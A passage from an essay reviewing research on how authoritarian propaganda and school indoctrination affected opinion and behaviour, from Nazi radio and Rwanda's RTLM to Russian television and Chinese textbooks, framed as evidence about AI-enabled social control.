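# What the record of authoritarian propaganda suggests about AI-enabled social control

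## How authoritarian governments use information, and how its effects are measured

An authoritarian government is one that citizens cannot vote out in a free election. Its rulers have to keep power by other means, and controlling information is one of the oldest. They run broadcasters, write school textbooks, ban rival accounts of events and keep files on people who might cause trouble. Economists and political scientists have measured how many of these efforts affected opinion and behaviour, from Nazi radio to Chinese social media. Their results offer evidence about what would change if a government had AI that could write to every citizen personally, watch what each of them did and judge who was loyal.

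The worry is that AI could concentrate power. Rulers have always needed many people to write, watch and punish for them. If machines did that work, a few people might take or keep power that nobody could get back from them.

*Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of the research, suggests that AI may matter less for creating new kinds of control than for changing the speed, cost and coordination of old ones. If so, the record of those older kinds is a sensible place to start.

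### Four tools

Propaganda is messages a government spreads to change what people believe, or what they think is safe to do. Censorship is deleting or blocking other people's messages, or making them tedious to reach. Surveillance is collecting information on identifiable people to deter, single out or punish them. Physical repression is punishment by arrest, prison, beatings or killing.

Governments rarely use one of these alone, and some acts belong to two categories at once. A televised confession punishes a dissident and also gives the evening news a story about his disloyalty. Officials who flood a website with celebrity gossip during a tense week are adding speech, but they are also making criticism harder to find. Talgatova treats surveillance as support for the other methods, since it helps officials decide which posts to delete, whom to arrest and which stories to push.

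Scholars disagree about how propaganda and repression fit together. In Talgatova's account, Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman treat propaganda as an alternative to repression, while Arda Gitmez, Pooya Molavi and Konstantin Sonin argue that the two complement each other and often rise together. If a government steps up its broadcasts and its arrests in the same month and protest then falls, nobody can tell from the fall alone which of them caused it. AI can be used for both propaganda and repression, but evidence about software that writes moving speeches is poor evidence about software that picks faces out of a crowd.

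### Three ways propaganda can act

The most obvious way propaganda works is by changing beliefs. For example, people hear that the economy is growing and conclude that the government is competent. Larreguy and Marshall (2019), in *The Incentives and Effects of Independent and Government-Controlled Media*, point out that even people who reason carefully can learn something from a biased station if they knew little beforehand. A government can also pay editors to leave out bad news, so that even careful people have no report to scrutinize.

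Propaganda can also work as signalling, by showing a government's strength or resolve whether or not anyone believes the content. A government that makes every channel carry the same dull speech shows that it controls them all. Viewers may laugh at the speech and still conclude that opposing the government would be unwise.

Propaganda can also influence people by changing what they expect others to do. Protesting is much safer in a crowd of a hundred thousand than in a group of ten, so each person's decision depends on how many others they expect to join. Larreguy and Marshall describe a model by the political scientist Andrew Little in which people who do not believe the propaganda act as if they did, because they expect enough of their neighbours to believe it. They also cite Timur Kuran's account of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, where many people privately opposed the regime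 but, without independent media, could not learn how many others did.

Scholars disagree about which of these three mechanisms governments mainly aim for. *Twisted Tongue* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) contrasts studies in which propaganda won people over with other scholars' view that persuasion was never its main purpose. All three mechanisms would keep people from protesting, so a lack of protest doesn't show which one is at work. Larreguy and Marshall conclude that existing studies have not decisively separated changed beliefs from changed expectations about others, and that persuasion is often hard to distinguish from coercion.

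### Opinions that people hide

Some people in a police state will say they support the president because they are afraid. Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means stating in public a view one does not hold in private. It makes the most natural way of measuring propaganda's effects, asking its audience what they think, unreliable.

One remedy is the list experiment. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes one conducted in Russia in January 2015 with about 1,600 respondents. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the names of three politicians (Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov) and told the interviewer how many they supported, without saying which. The other half saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. Because the groups were random,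 the difference of 0.81 should be due to Putin, which implies that 81 percent of respondents supported him. Asked directly, 86 percent said they did. The list estimate has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the gap is not evidence that respondents lied.

The count does not hide the answer of someone who supports all four men or none of them, so researchers also ask directly about the harmless names to see how often this happens.

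Frye and colleagues found a bigger problem when they repeated the exercise. In March 2021, 63 percent of respondents said they supported Putin when asked directly, while two list experiments put the figure at 40 and 44 percent. This gap is weak evidence that about a fifth of Russians were hiding their opposition, because a placebo experiment that month found a similar gap for Fidel Castro, whom nobody has reason to fear discussing. His support was 56 percent when respondents were asked directly and 34 percent in the list experiment. The most likely explanation is that people undercount when a list gets longer, which the researchers call artificial deflation.

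Fear probably doesn't explain the gap between Putin's support in direct questions and in the list experiment. A gap also appeared for Castro, whom Russians had little reason to be nervous about. Support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was about the same by either method, although the authorities had arrested him that January and respondents had more reason to hide their views of him. Frye and colleagues conclude, without claiming certainty, that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, and that seems right. Without a placebo such as the Castro question, a list experiment is weak evidence of hidden dissent, even if the gap is large.

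There are other indirect approaches:

- *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares how often people answer "don't know" or refuse to answer when the question is about the regime with how often they do so on harmless political questions.
- Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, look for patterns across a person's answers that separate real supporters and candid non-supporters from people who are faking.
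- In the endorsement experiments that EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes, researchers ask about a policy and tell only some respondents that a certain politician backs it, so that nobody has to give a view of the politician.

Researchers can also measure behavior rather than opinions by counting votes, protests or applications to leave the country. Fear affects behavior too, but it distorts a secret ballot less than an answer to an interviewer.

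### Audiences that chose, or were chosen

Even if people answered honestly, the effect of propaganda would be hard to measure, because governments aim it at particular places and people, and audiences pick the channels they already like. Larreguy and Marshall give the example of Mexico's 2000 election, where a survey that followed the same voters over time found that viewers of a channel that favored one candidate came to like him more. The channel may have persuaded them, or they may have come to like him for other reasons and then switched to a channel that matched their views.

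To isolate the effect of propaganda, researchers look for cases where something unrelated to politics determined who received it. Radio waves travel roughly in straight lines, so a ridge can leave one village with clear reception and a similar village behind it with static. Researchers use the location, power and direction of each transmitter, along with the terrain, to calculate how strong the signal should be at every point. They then compare places that differ in predicted signal strength but are otherwise alike. Studies of Nazi radio and of the broadcasts before and during the Rwandan genocide have used this method.

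Broadcasts that cross borders also let researchers compare people with and without reception. West German television reached only some East German districts, and Serbian radio reached some Croatian villages but not their neighbours. Broadcasters usually do not choose who receives their signal across a border, which removes one source of bias. The two groups may still differ in other ways, so researchers have to check for this.

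Researchers measure the effect of schooling by comparing birth cohorts. China introduced new textbooks in different provinces in different years, so students born a year apart could learn from different books. Researchers take the change in attitudes from older to younger students in a province that had switched, and subtract the same change in a province that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that attitudes in the two provinces would have moved in parallel without the reform. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) uses the Chinese reform as a test case.

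In a randomised survey experiment, researchers show a news clip or an official slogan to a randomly chosen half of the respondents, then ask everyone the same questions. No design gives clearer evidence of cause and effect, but the setting is artificial. Each respondent sees the message alone, with no neighbours to argue with or watch, even though a large part of propaganda's purpose is to influence how people react to one another.

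The natural comparisons also have weaknesses. Many people who could receive a strong signal did not listen, so the difference between villages understates the effect on actual listeners. That difference also reflects everything the station broadcast, including music and football. All of these designs also need some people who missed the message. Where a government controls all the channels and a scandal never gets out, there is no comparison group, so researchers know least about the most complete forms of control.

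### The persuasion rate

Studies with such different designs produce numbers that are hard to compare. The usual common scale is the persuasion rate: the share of people who received a message, and would not otherwise have acted as it asks, who then did so. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence from advertising, elections, charity and finance, give the formula:

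**f = [(y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C)] / (1 − y_0)**

Here y is the share of a group who take the action the message promotes, and e is the share who received the message. T marks the group with access to the message, C marks the comparison group, and y_0 is the share who would have taken the action without the message. f is the difference in behaviour between the groups, divided by the difference in exposure, then divided by the share who would not have taken the action without the message.

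In a hypothetical example, a hill blocks state radio from one of two similar regions. In the region with reception, 30 percent of people listen and 44 percent support the ruling party. Behind the hill, nobody listens and 41 percent support it. Dividing the difference in support (0.03) by the share who listen (0.30) gives 0.10, and dividing that by the share who did not already support the party (0.59) gives about 0.17. The radio therefore persuaded roughly 17 percent of the listeners it could have persuaded, a much larger effect than the 3-point difference between the regions.

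Nobody behind the hill listened, so the 41 percent there can be used as y_0. If some people in the comparison group do hear the message, this is only an approximation, but a close one when those people are few or the effect is small.

Converting effects to persuasion rates can reconcile results that look far apart. The arrival of Fox News on local cable moved the vote in American towns by about 0.4 points, and free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* moved it by 11.2 points, but the persuasion rates are 11.6 and 20 percent, respectively. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the usual range for partisan news at 10 to 20 percent. That range is a useful benchmark for propaganda, but most of the evidence comes from countries where voters could easily hear the other side.

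The rate is accurate only if the exposure figure is. If 15 percent of the first region had listened instead of 30, the same 3 points would imply a rate of 34 percent.

The common measure also depends on listeners being like everyone else, and *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows how large the error can be when they aren't. In a hypothetical town, 80 percent already vote for the ruling party, and the only people who tune in to a new station are opponents who make up a tenth of the town. The station wins over half of them, so support rises by 5 points. The formula divides 0.05 by 0.10 and then by 0.20, which gives 250 percent, when the true figure for listeners is 50 percent. According to the abstract of the paper's published version, the common measure often overstates the causal rate. For a whole population, including people who never tuned in, Jun and Lee derive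 a range rather than a single number. In the invented regions above, it would run from 5 to 100 percent, because nobody knows how the 70 percent who did not listen would have reacted.

An error in the other direction matters more under authoritarian rule. The formula gives the true rate only if the message drives nobody away. On that assumption, Jun and Lee divide an audience into people already persuaded, people the message can persuade and people it never will. But propaganda can backfire, meaning that it measurably moves opinion or behaviour against the sender's aim, as Nazi radio did in places without a history of anti-Semitism. Suppose that out of every 100 listeners in the invented region, the broadcasts won over 15 and repelled 5. The net gain is still 10 and the formula still gives 17 percent, but the station persuaded 15 of the 59 listeners who were not already supporters, about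 25 percent, and lost an eighth of its existing supporters. An average effect near zero might therefore mean that the message moved nobody, or that it repelled about as many people as it won over.

The rate also does not distinguish between the three ways propaganda can act. A man who hears a broadcast, decides that resistance is hopeless and votes for the ruling party is counted as persuaded, even if he believed none of it.

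## Radio, television and rallies

The clearest evidence on political broadcasting comes from Germany, where the same transmitters carried opposite messages within four years. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses those changes to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote while the party's opponents ran the stations and after the party took them over.

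### German radio before and after Hitler took office

In the late 1920s German radio stations broadcast concerts, lectures, sport and weather reports, and avoided politics. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations Germany owed under the Treaty of Versailles. The government responded by broadcasting pro-government and pro-democratic talks and news, and for the next three years it kept the Nazis off the radio almost completely. On 30 January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and gained control of the stations. Nazi politicians had appeared on the radio four times in the previous ten years. In the five weeks before the election of March 1933 they appeared 28 times, and Hitler, who had never been allowed on the air before, spoke 16 times.

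Adena and colleagues compared how the Nazi vote changed in 958 districts with strong or weak predicted radio signals. Much of Germany is flat, so hills alone did not create enough variation in signal strength, and the researchers also had to rely on distance from the transmitter. That is a weakness because transmitters stood in or near big cities, where people voted differently anyway. The comparison therefore depends on controls for population, distance to a large city and how each district voted in 1924.

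The timing of the effects is more convincing evidence than their geographic pattern. Signal strength had no relation to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. Its estimated effect was negative in 1930 and positive in 1933, even when the researchers used each district's signal strength from a single year throughout. If some hidden difference between districts were responsible, its effect would have had to reverse just when the programmes' political slant did.

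Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 percent, and 41.0 percent in March 1933 instead of 43.9 percent. The estimated 2.9 points that radio added in March 1933 were about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932, a period when the government also arrested Communist leaders and Nazi violence spread. Hitler was already chancellor by the March election, so radio helped him consolidate power rather than reach it.

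Joseph Goebbels, who ran Nazi propaganda, wrote of that campaign, "We shall stage a masterpiece of propaganda." The campaign's persuasion rate was 9.8 percent, a little below that of Fox News. The democratic government's 1930 broadcasts had a rate of 36.8 percent. Both German figures assume that four voters listened to each subscribed set. They also measure different things, because the government was asking people not to vote for extremists, which they could do by choosing any other party or staying at home, while the Nazis were asking for a vote. The Nazi campaign was also shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom had a radio.

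Radio seems to have had a much larger effect on party membership. Adena and colleagues attribute to it 58 percent of the members who joined in the first two months of Nazi broadcasting. Some of these people may have changed their politics, while others may have learned from the radio who was now in charge and joined to help their careers. The membership figures do not show how many people did each.

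### Denunciations and old antisemitism

After Hitler abolished competitive elections, votes no longer measured what people thought, so Adena and colleagues looked at acts that ordinary Germans chose to commit. They counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, mostly after denunciations by other residents, and the antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938. Where the radio signal was stronger by one standard deviation, a typical difference between cities, there were 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. Radio had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials largely organised.

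These averages combine opposite effects. During the Black Death of 1348–1350, mobs in some German towns attacked their Jewish residents, while other towns with Jewish communities had no pogrom. Adena and colleagues used this history as an indicator of how strong local antisemitism was. In cities with a past pogrom, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In cities without one, the same increase in signal strength lowered deportations by 28 percent and letters by 45 percent.

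The researchers again found that radio had more effect where antisemitism was stronger when they measured antisemitism by the 1924 vote for a far-right antisemitic party. This second measure helps because a massacre six centuries earlier is a questionable measure of opinion in the 1930s. The finding that the effect reversed where antisemitism was weak is less secure, because it depends mainly on the medieval measure.

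If the fall in denunciations is real, the broadcasts probably did more than assure antisemites that nobody would punish them, since that assurance could have increased denunciations or left them unchanged but could hardly have reduced them. Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the effect came from changed beliefs. Listeners who knew that the claims about Jews were false may have thought worse of the regime that made them, and some may have hidden Jews as a result. Jews in those towns may also have heard the broadcasts and fled, which would have left fewer people to deport, though this explains the fall in letters less well.

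### Hitler's speeches

Before 1933 Hitler had to reach voters in person. From 1925, state governments in much of Germany considered his speeches dangerous enough to ban, and attendance at Nazi meetings fell during the bans. After Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, he made 455 public appearances in six years, before crowds totaling at least 4.5 million people. These speeches should have won many votes if any campaign speeches do, and *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested whether they did.

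Hitler tended to speak in populous places and, once he began to travel by plane, near airfields. Simply comparing the places he visited with those he didn't would therefore mix up the effect of his speeches with the reasons he went there. Selb and Munzert estimated how likely each county was to receive a visit, paired each visited county with an unvisited county that had been about as likely to be visited, and compared how the vote changed in both. A county counted as visited if its centre lay within ten kilometres of a speech. They excluded its near neighbours in case people there had travelled to hear Hitler and talked about it at home.

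Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within one percent of the electorate in either direction, and hardly any differed reliably from zero. Larger crowds and repeat visits made no consistent difference. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and spoke 21 times. Hertie School's *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*, a press release about the study, puts his gain at one to two percentage points in the areas close to his speeches, but he lost the runoff by 16 points.

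In 1930, by contrast, turnout fell by 2.4 points in the areas where Hitler had spoken. The Communists apparently lost votes as a result, and the Nazi share of the electorate did not rise. Selb and Munzert connect the drop in turnout with the organised violence that often accompanied Nazi events, which would mean that the rallies kept some opponents from voting.

The study can detect only differences between places. If news of the rallies made the party look energetic everywhere, it would have raised the Nazi vote in visited and unvisited counties alike, and the comparison would miss it. Selb and Munzert think this effect was small, because the press was fragmented, the party's national newspaper had few readers and the radio was closed to Hitler. They also leave open whether his speeches raised money or recruited members. Even so, the party gained little from Hitler's appearances and nearly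 three points from five weeks on the radio. Monopoly control of a medium that reached people at home seems to have helped the party more than Hitler's skill as a speaker.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the plane of Rwanda's president, and extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government. Over the next hundred days soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Hutu hardliners had founded a popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the year before. Its broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders of instigating genocide.

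Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the killing the station caused. Rwanda is hilly almost everywhere, which makes it a better natural experiment than Germany. He compared villages in the same commune, a small administrative area, and controlled for their distance from the transmitter, altitude and ruggedness. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people local courts prosecuted after the genocide, which was about 77,000 for organised violence, mainly by militias, and about 432,000 for violence by individuals.

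A village with full reception had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than a similar village with none. Few villages had close to full reception, so the national effect was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly 10 percent of the total.

Much of the effect on militias occurred outside the villages that could hear the broadcasts. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbours within ten kilometres had reception, whether or not the villages themselves had it. By one estimate, the station added about 6,000 militia members directly and 16,000 through neighbouring villages. This fits interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders who heard the broadcasts and then went from place to place recruiting. The same study found no such spread in violence by individuals.

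Reception of Radio Rwanda, the older government station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, had no relation to the violence. This makes it less likely that RTLM's apparent effect came from radio in general or from other differences between villages with good and poor reception. Prosecutions are an imperfect record of who killed, since a village where nobody survived would have had fewer witnesses. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore checked a household survey from 1999–2000 and found that mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children.

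This evidence does not show that the radio made 51,000 people hate Tutsis. RTLM also told listeners that the new government would not punish killing or looting, and that Hutus who refused to take part were accomplices of the enemy. The threat was credible, because militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Someone who believed nothing the station said about Tutsis could still conclude from its broadcasts that joining in was safer or more profitable than refusing.

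### Whether reception means listening

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the station, not who listened. In Zambia and Kenya, where researchers have studied radio habits closely, people carried their sets to the fields and listened together in bars and markets. Rwandans seem to have done much the same. A farmer might live in a valley without a signal but work all day on a slope with a good one. Danning repeats a story about a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then told people what he had heard.

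He adds that 34 percent of households owned a radio, although only about 20 percent of the population had reception on Yanagizawa-Drott's measure. That mismatch proves little, because the ownership figure comes from a 1991 census, two years before RTLM existed, when people had bought their radios to hear other broadcasts.

Danning also argues that if the broadcasts mattered, knowing which villages had reception should help predict which had more killing. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, tested it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this with a hundred random divisions of the data. For a random pair of villages, the model had a 64.4 percent chance of correctly picking the one with more perpetrators when it included the radio variable, and a 64.5 percent chance when it did not. For militia violence alone, the figure was 63.7 percent either way.

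Neither argument refutes the original result. If many people without a signal at home heard RTLM elsewhere, listening varied less between villages than reception did, and comparing villages by reception would understate the station's effect. The comparison would overstate the effect only if the errors were related to violence. Danning suggests this could have happened because a government programme had moved many families to hillsides or valley bottoms, but he does not show that it did.

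The prediction test is also a poor way to detect a cause with a modest effect. Villages differed enormously in how many people took part, for reasons such as population and local politics. A typical difference in reception changed participation by 12 or 13 percent, which would rarely change which of two villages had more participants. The test does show that a map of radio coverage would have been nearly useless for identifying the villages in most danger.

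Danning's other evidence is harder to dismiss. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them face to face. Straus also noted that RTLM broadcast its most extreme material after most of the killing was over. In one commune the killing began nearly two weeks after the president's death, a day after his successor visited. This evidence is compatible with RTLM having caused a tenth of the violence. Danning accepts that the station had some effect, since it told killers where to find particular victims.

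RTLM therefore probably drew more people into the genocide, but most of the killers would probably have taken part without it. The figure of 51,000 is less certain. Nearly a third of it comes from the estimated spread between villages, and the low end of that estimate's margin of error is about a quarter of its central value.

### Rwandan state radio after the genocide

Tutsi-led rebels ended the genocide in July 1994, and their leader, Paul Kagame, later became president. His government has tried to replace Hutu and Tutsi identities with a single Rwandan one, partly through Radio Rwanda. In *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019), Blouin and Mukand used the same hills to study whether the broadcasts changed how people saw each other. They tested 438 people in 52 villages, only some of which could receive the station.

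Asking about ethnic prejudice directly would have been pointless, because Rwandan law punishes "genocide ideology" and defines it so broadly that mocking someone can qualify. The ruling party has informants in the villages, and people under suspicion can lose access to cooperatives and public services or go to prison. So Blouin and Mukand used indirect tests. In one, participants saw pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men, each paired with neutral statements, and later had to recall who had said what. A person who keeps confusing men of the same group is probably sorting them by ethnicity. People in villages with radio reception were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to do this.

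They were also about 16 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other group as a partner for a shared task. In a game where each player decides how much money to entrust to another, their private offers to members of the other group were 47 percent higher. Offers within their own group were no higher, so the radio had not made people more trusting in general.

A public version of the game provides the most useful evidence on hidden opinions. In villages without reception, people offered over 25 percent more in public than in private, as one would expect if they were exaggerating their tolerance. In villages with reception, public and private offers were about the same. Preference falsification cannot easily explain this, since it would make people generous only when others could see them.

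The sample is small, but this is good evidence that propaganda can change private attitudes under a secure authoritarian government. The law, the informants and compulsory community work reached villages with and without a signal, so the comparison measures what radio added to these controls, not what it could have done by itself. Without the penalties for hostile speech, neighbours might have contradicted the broadcasts every day.

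### Russian television and online video

In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the country's only independent television station campaigned against the government party. A 2011 study by Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared areas that could receive the station with areas that could not. Adena and colleagues, who include those three researchers, put the persuasion rate of the station's message at 65 percent, far above the usual range for partisan news. As with the German broadcasts of 1930, viewers could comply by voting for any other party or by not voting. Still, a single critical channel appears to have hurt the government's party more than most propaganda helps the side it promotes.

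By 2018 the Kremlin controlled television and the opposition had moved online. A YouTube film by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny about Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev's hidden wealth had drawn over seven million views in a week and set off protests. Ten days before the presidential election of March 2018, the television presenter Vladimir Solovyov used social media to release a flattering documentary about Vladimir Putin's role in world politics.

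Rochlitz, Schoors and Zakharov (2023), in *Can Authoritarian Propaganda Compete with the Opposition on Social Media?*, used the two films in an experiment. Just before the election, interviewers phoned 1,533 people in six medium-sized cities and asked how they intended to vote. They then asked a random third whether they had seen the Putin film, and another third whether they had seen Navalny's. They described the film as they asked, and afterwards texted a link. The last third heard about neither film. After the election the interviewers called back and reached 862 people.

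Overall, the Putin film made no difference to the share of people who said they had voted for him, while Navalny's film reduced it by 9 percentage points. But among people who relied only on sources such as television and newspapers for news, the Putin film raised his reported vote by 12 to 15 points. Among people who got some of their news online and were dissatisfied with the government, it lowered his reported vote by 16 points.

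These results need some caution. Only 212 people relied entirely on offline news, about 70 in each arm of the experiment, and dividing them by satisfaction with the government makes the groups smaller still. Participants also reported their own votes. The question about Navalny's film mentioned that it had over 26 million views and had started protests across the country, so people learned how many others were angry even if they had never watched it. That could have changed their vote without changing their opinion of Medvedev.

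In *How Propaganda Works*, Shirikov (2022) offers an explanation for why the Putin film worked only on its maker's usual audience. He argues that a ruler with a large base of supporters, and an opposition politically far from them, has little need to convert anyone. State media can keep the majority together by telling supporters what they already believe. The supporters then conclude that these outlets are on their side and trust them more.

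Shirikov's surveys and experiments in Russia fit this account. Putin's supporters were much more likely than his critics to believe stories that matched official propaganda, and tended to reject stories that contradicted it. Many considered state outlets accurate and trusted them more than independent ones. Surveys from many countries also show higher trust in the media under authoritarian governments than in democracies, and a wider gap in trust between supporters of the ruling party and everyone else. Fear of criticising state media could produce some of that pattern, but it would not explain why Russians in an experiment accept one story and reject another.

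Affirmation cannot be the whole explanation. In the 2018 experiment, the Putin film had its largest positive effect, 23 points, on offline viewers who were dissatisfied with the government. That estimate comes from a very small group, but if it is roughly right, state media can persuade critics who hear little else.

Short experiments are also likely to underestimate affirmation. A Putin supporter in the comparison group misses one film but still watches state television that evening. Researchers would need to know what he would think after years without state television to learn how much his loyalty depends on it.

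### Prior beliefs, competition and control of the channel

An audience's existing beliefs affect how it responds to propaganda, but not always in the same way. Nazi radio worked best on people who were already antisemitic and backfired on others. Blouin and Mukand note that exposure to Serbian radio stirred up anti-Serbian feeling in Croatia. Yet Navalny's film reduced Putin's vote among people satisfied with the government and had no effect on those who were dissatisfied. Radio Rwanda softened ethnic divisions even though one group had recently tried to exterminate the other.

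A plausible explanation is that people resist claims that contradict what they know from their own lives, and are easier to persuade about things they know little about. A German with Jewish neighbours could judge for himself whether they were plotting against him. A Russian who approved of the government and watched only state television had probably never heard about Medvedev's estates, while the government's critics were hardly surprised to learn of them. If so, propaganda should work best on distant subjects, such as foreign policy and events abroad, and worst on everyday ones, such as the price of food.

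Access to other sources seems to make people harder to persuade, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Russians who read news online were about 42 on average and those who did not were about 58, so the difference between the two groups might reflect age or temperament as much as what they had read. In Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott found signs that RTLM had more effect where fewer people could read. Those people had less access to newspapers, but they were also less educated.

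The case that control of the channel matters is stronger, because in Germany control changed while the audience and the transmitters stayed nearly the same. Part of the value of control is that a ruler can take rivals off the air. By the summer of 1933 the Nazis had closed every independent newspaper, and they later prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations. Russia's government took a similar course after it failed to match Navalny online. He survived a murder attempt in August 2020, and the authorities imprisoned him when he returned to Russia in January 2021. Rochlitz and colleagues suggest that the strength of his campaign may help explain why the government stopped tolerating the opposition and set out to crush it.

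## Indoctrination in schools

A government that controls the schools can teach children for years, and children have to attend, whereas adults can switch off a radio. To measure the effects of this teaching, researchers have to separate them from the effects of everything else that happened to the same generation.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Nazi schools taught racial hatred in every subject. In one mathematics exercise, pupils had to use the number of Jews in Germany and the total population to calculate the percentage of "aliens". Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race.

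*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looks for traces of this teaching in national surveys from 1996 and 2006. The surveys asked roughly 5,300 Germans in 264 towns and cities for their views on Jews. The paper focuses on three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. It classifies respondents as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to all three.

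About 4 percent of all respondents met that definition, but about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s did. That is almost three times the share among people born after 1950, and more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or 1940s.

The figure for people born in the 1920s is puzzling, because many of them spent longer in Nazi schools. Their answers were more hostile on average than those of other generations, but only the women were more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, where casualties were especially high, and they show that fewer men of that age survived from places with more antisemitic activity. This explanation is reasonable, but they needed it only because the results for men did not fit the simple pattern of longer Nazi schooling producing more committed antisemites.

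Nazi schooling also had more effect where children were likely to hear antisemitic opinions at home. Voigtländer and Voth measured older prejudice by the votes antisemitic parties won in parliamentary elections between 1890 and 1912. Their estimates imply that being born in the 1930s added about 4 percentage points to the chance of being a committed antisemite where those parties had won no votes, and about 8 points where they had averaged 10 percent of the vote. Unlike Nazi radio, schooling does not seem to have backfired where older prejudice was weak.

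Schoolchildren also heard the radio and went to the cinema, so Voigtländer and Voth checked whether the increase was larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head. It was not, and the estimates were close enough to zero to make a large effect unlikely. They conclude that schools and youth organisations probably caused most of the increase.

This argument works by elimination, because every town had Nazi schools and a Hitler Youth. There is no untouched town for comparison, and the effects of the schools can't be separated from those of the Hitler Youth. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, which might have embittered them whatever they had learned in class. But it is hard to see why the war would have had a stronger effect in districts that had voted for antisemites before 1914.

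### China's new politics textbooks

China's textbook reform allows a much cleaner comparison because provinces adopted it at different times. Between 2004 and 2010, almost every province introduced new high-school politics books, which the government had commissioned to shape students' opinions. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013 and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones.

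Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic, but were also warier of letting ordinary people choose their leaders, which matches the books' account of "socialist democracy". They were more sceptical of free markets and less likely to own stocks or bonds. The shifts in opinion were modest, typically 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation.

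Other parts of the reform had no clear effect. Students did not feel reliably more Chinese or closer to ethnic minorities, and they were no more active in politics. The government had also wanted students to care more about the environment, but if anything they cared less. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, another of the government's priorities.

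The median persuasion rate across the questions was 8 percent, and more than a quarter of them had rates above 20 percent. Cantoni and colleagues consider this large compared with the effects of media, citing rates of 3 to 8 percent for Fox News and 4 to 5 percent for Serbian radio in Croatia. Their Fox News range is lower than DellaVigna and Gentzkow's figure. The textbook rates measure the effect of revising the books. The Communist Party had also approved the old versions, so nobody in the study had learned politics from an independent textbook.

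There are some signs that the students believed what they wrote. Their trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not change, so the new books had not simply taught them to sound agreeable. About 65 percent rated their trust in local government at 3 out of 5 or lower, which frightened students would be unlikely to do. The effects were also no larger among cautious students, who had the most reason to hide their opinions.

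A bigger concern is that fewer than one in five students answered the survey, and those who did may differ from the rest. The researchers later sent recruiters to the dormitories, where 347 students who had not taken the online survey completed it on paper. Their results were similar to the online results on trust in government and on markets, but quite different on whether ordinary people can choose good leaders. The finding about trust is therefore more reliable than the one about democracy.

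Some students may have changed their minds because they learned facts. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new books were more likely to know that China holds village elections. Someone who learns this might reasonably consider the country a little more democratic, though the books did not emphasize how little these elections decide.

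### Communist schools in Poland and East Germany

By 1949 Polish schools had adopted the Soviet model, and pupils recited ideological poems and sang communist anthems. In 1954, the year after Stalin's death, the government removed most of the ideological content, even from mathematics and physical education, and left the rest of the curriculum unchanged. *Long-lasting effects of indoctrination in school* (Costa-Font, García Hombrados and Nicińska, 2024) uses this change to estimate how the ideological teaching affected pupils.

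The researchers compared children born just before and just after New Year. Polish children started school in the year they turned seven, so a child born in January started a year later than one born a few weeks earlier, in December. If both were already at school in 1954, the January child had one more year of lessons under the new curriculum. Children who start later may do better anyway, so the researchers subtracted the gap between January and December children in a younger group, who had all started school after the reform.

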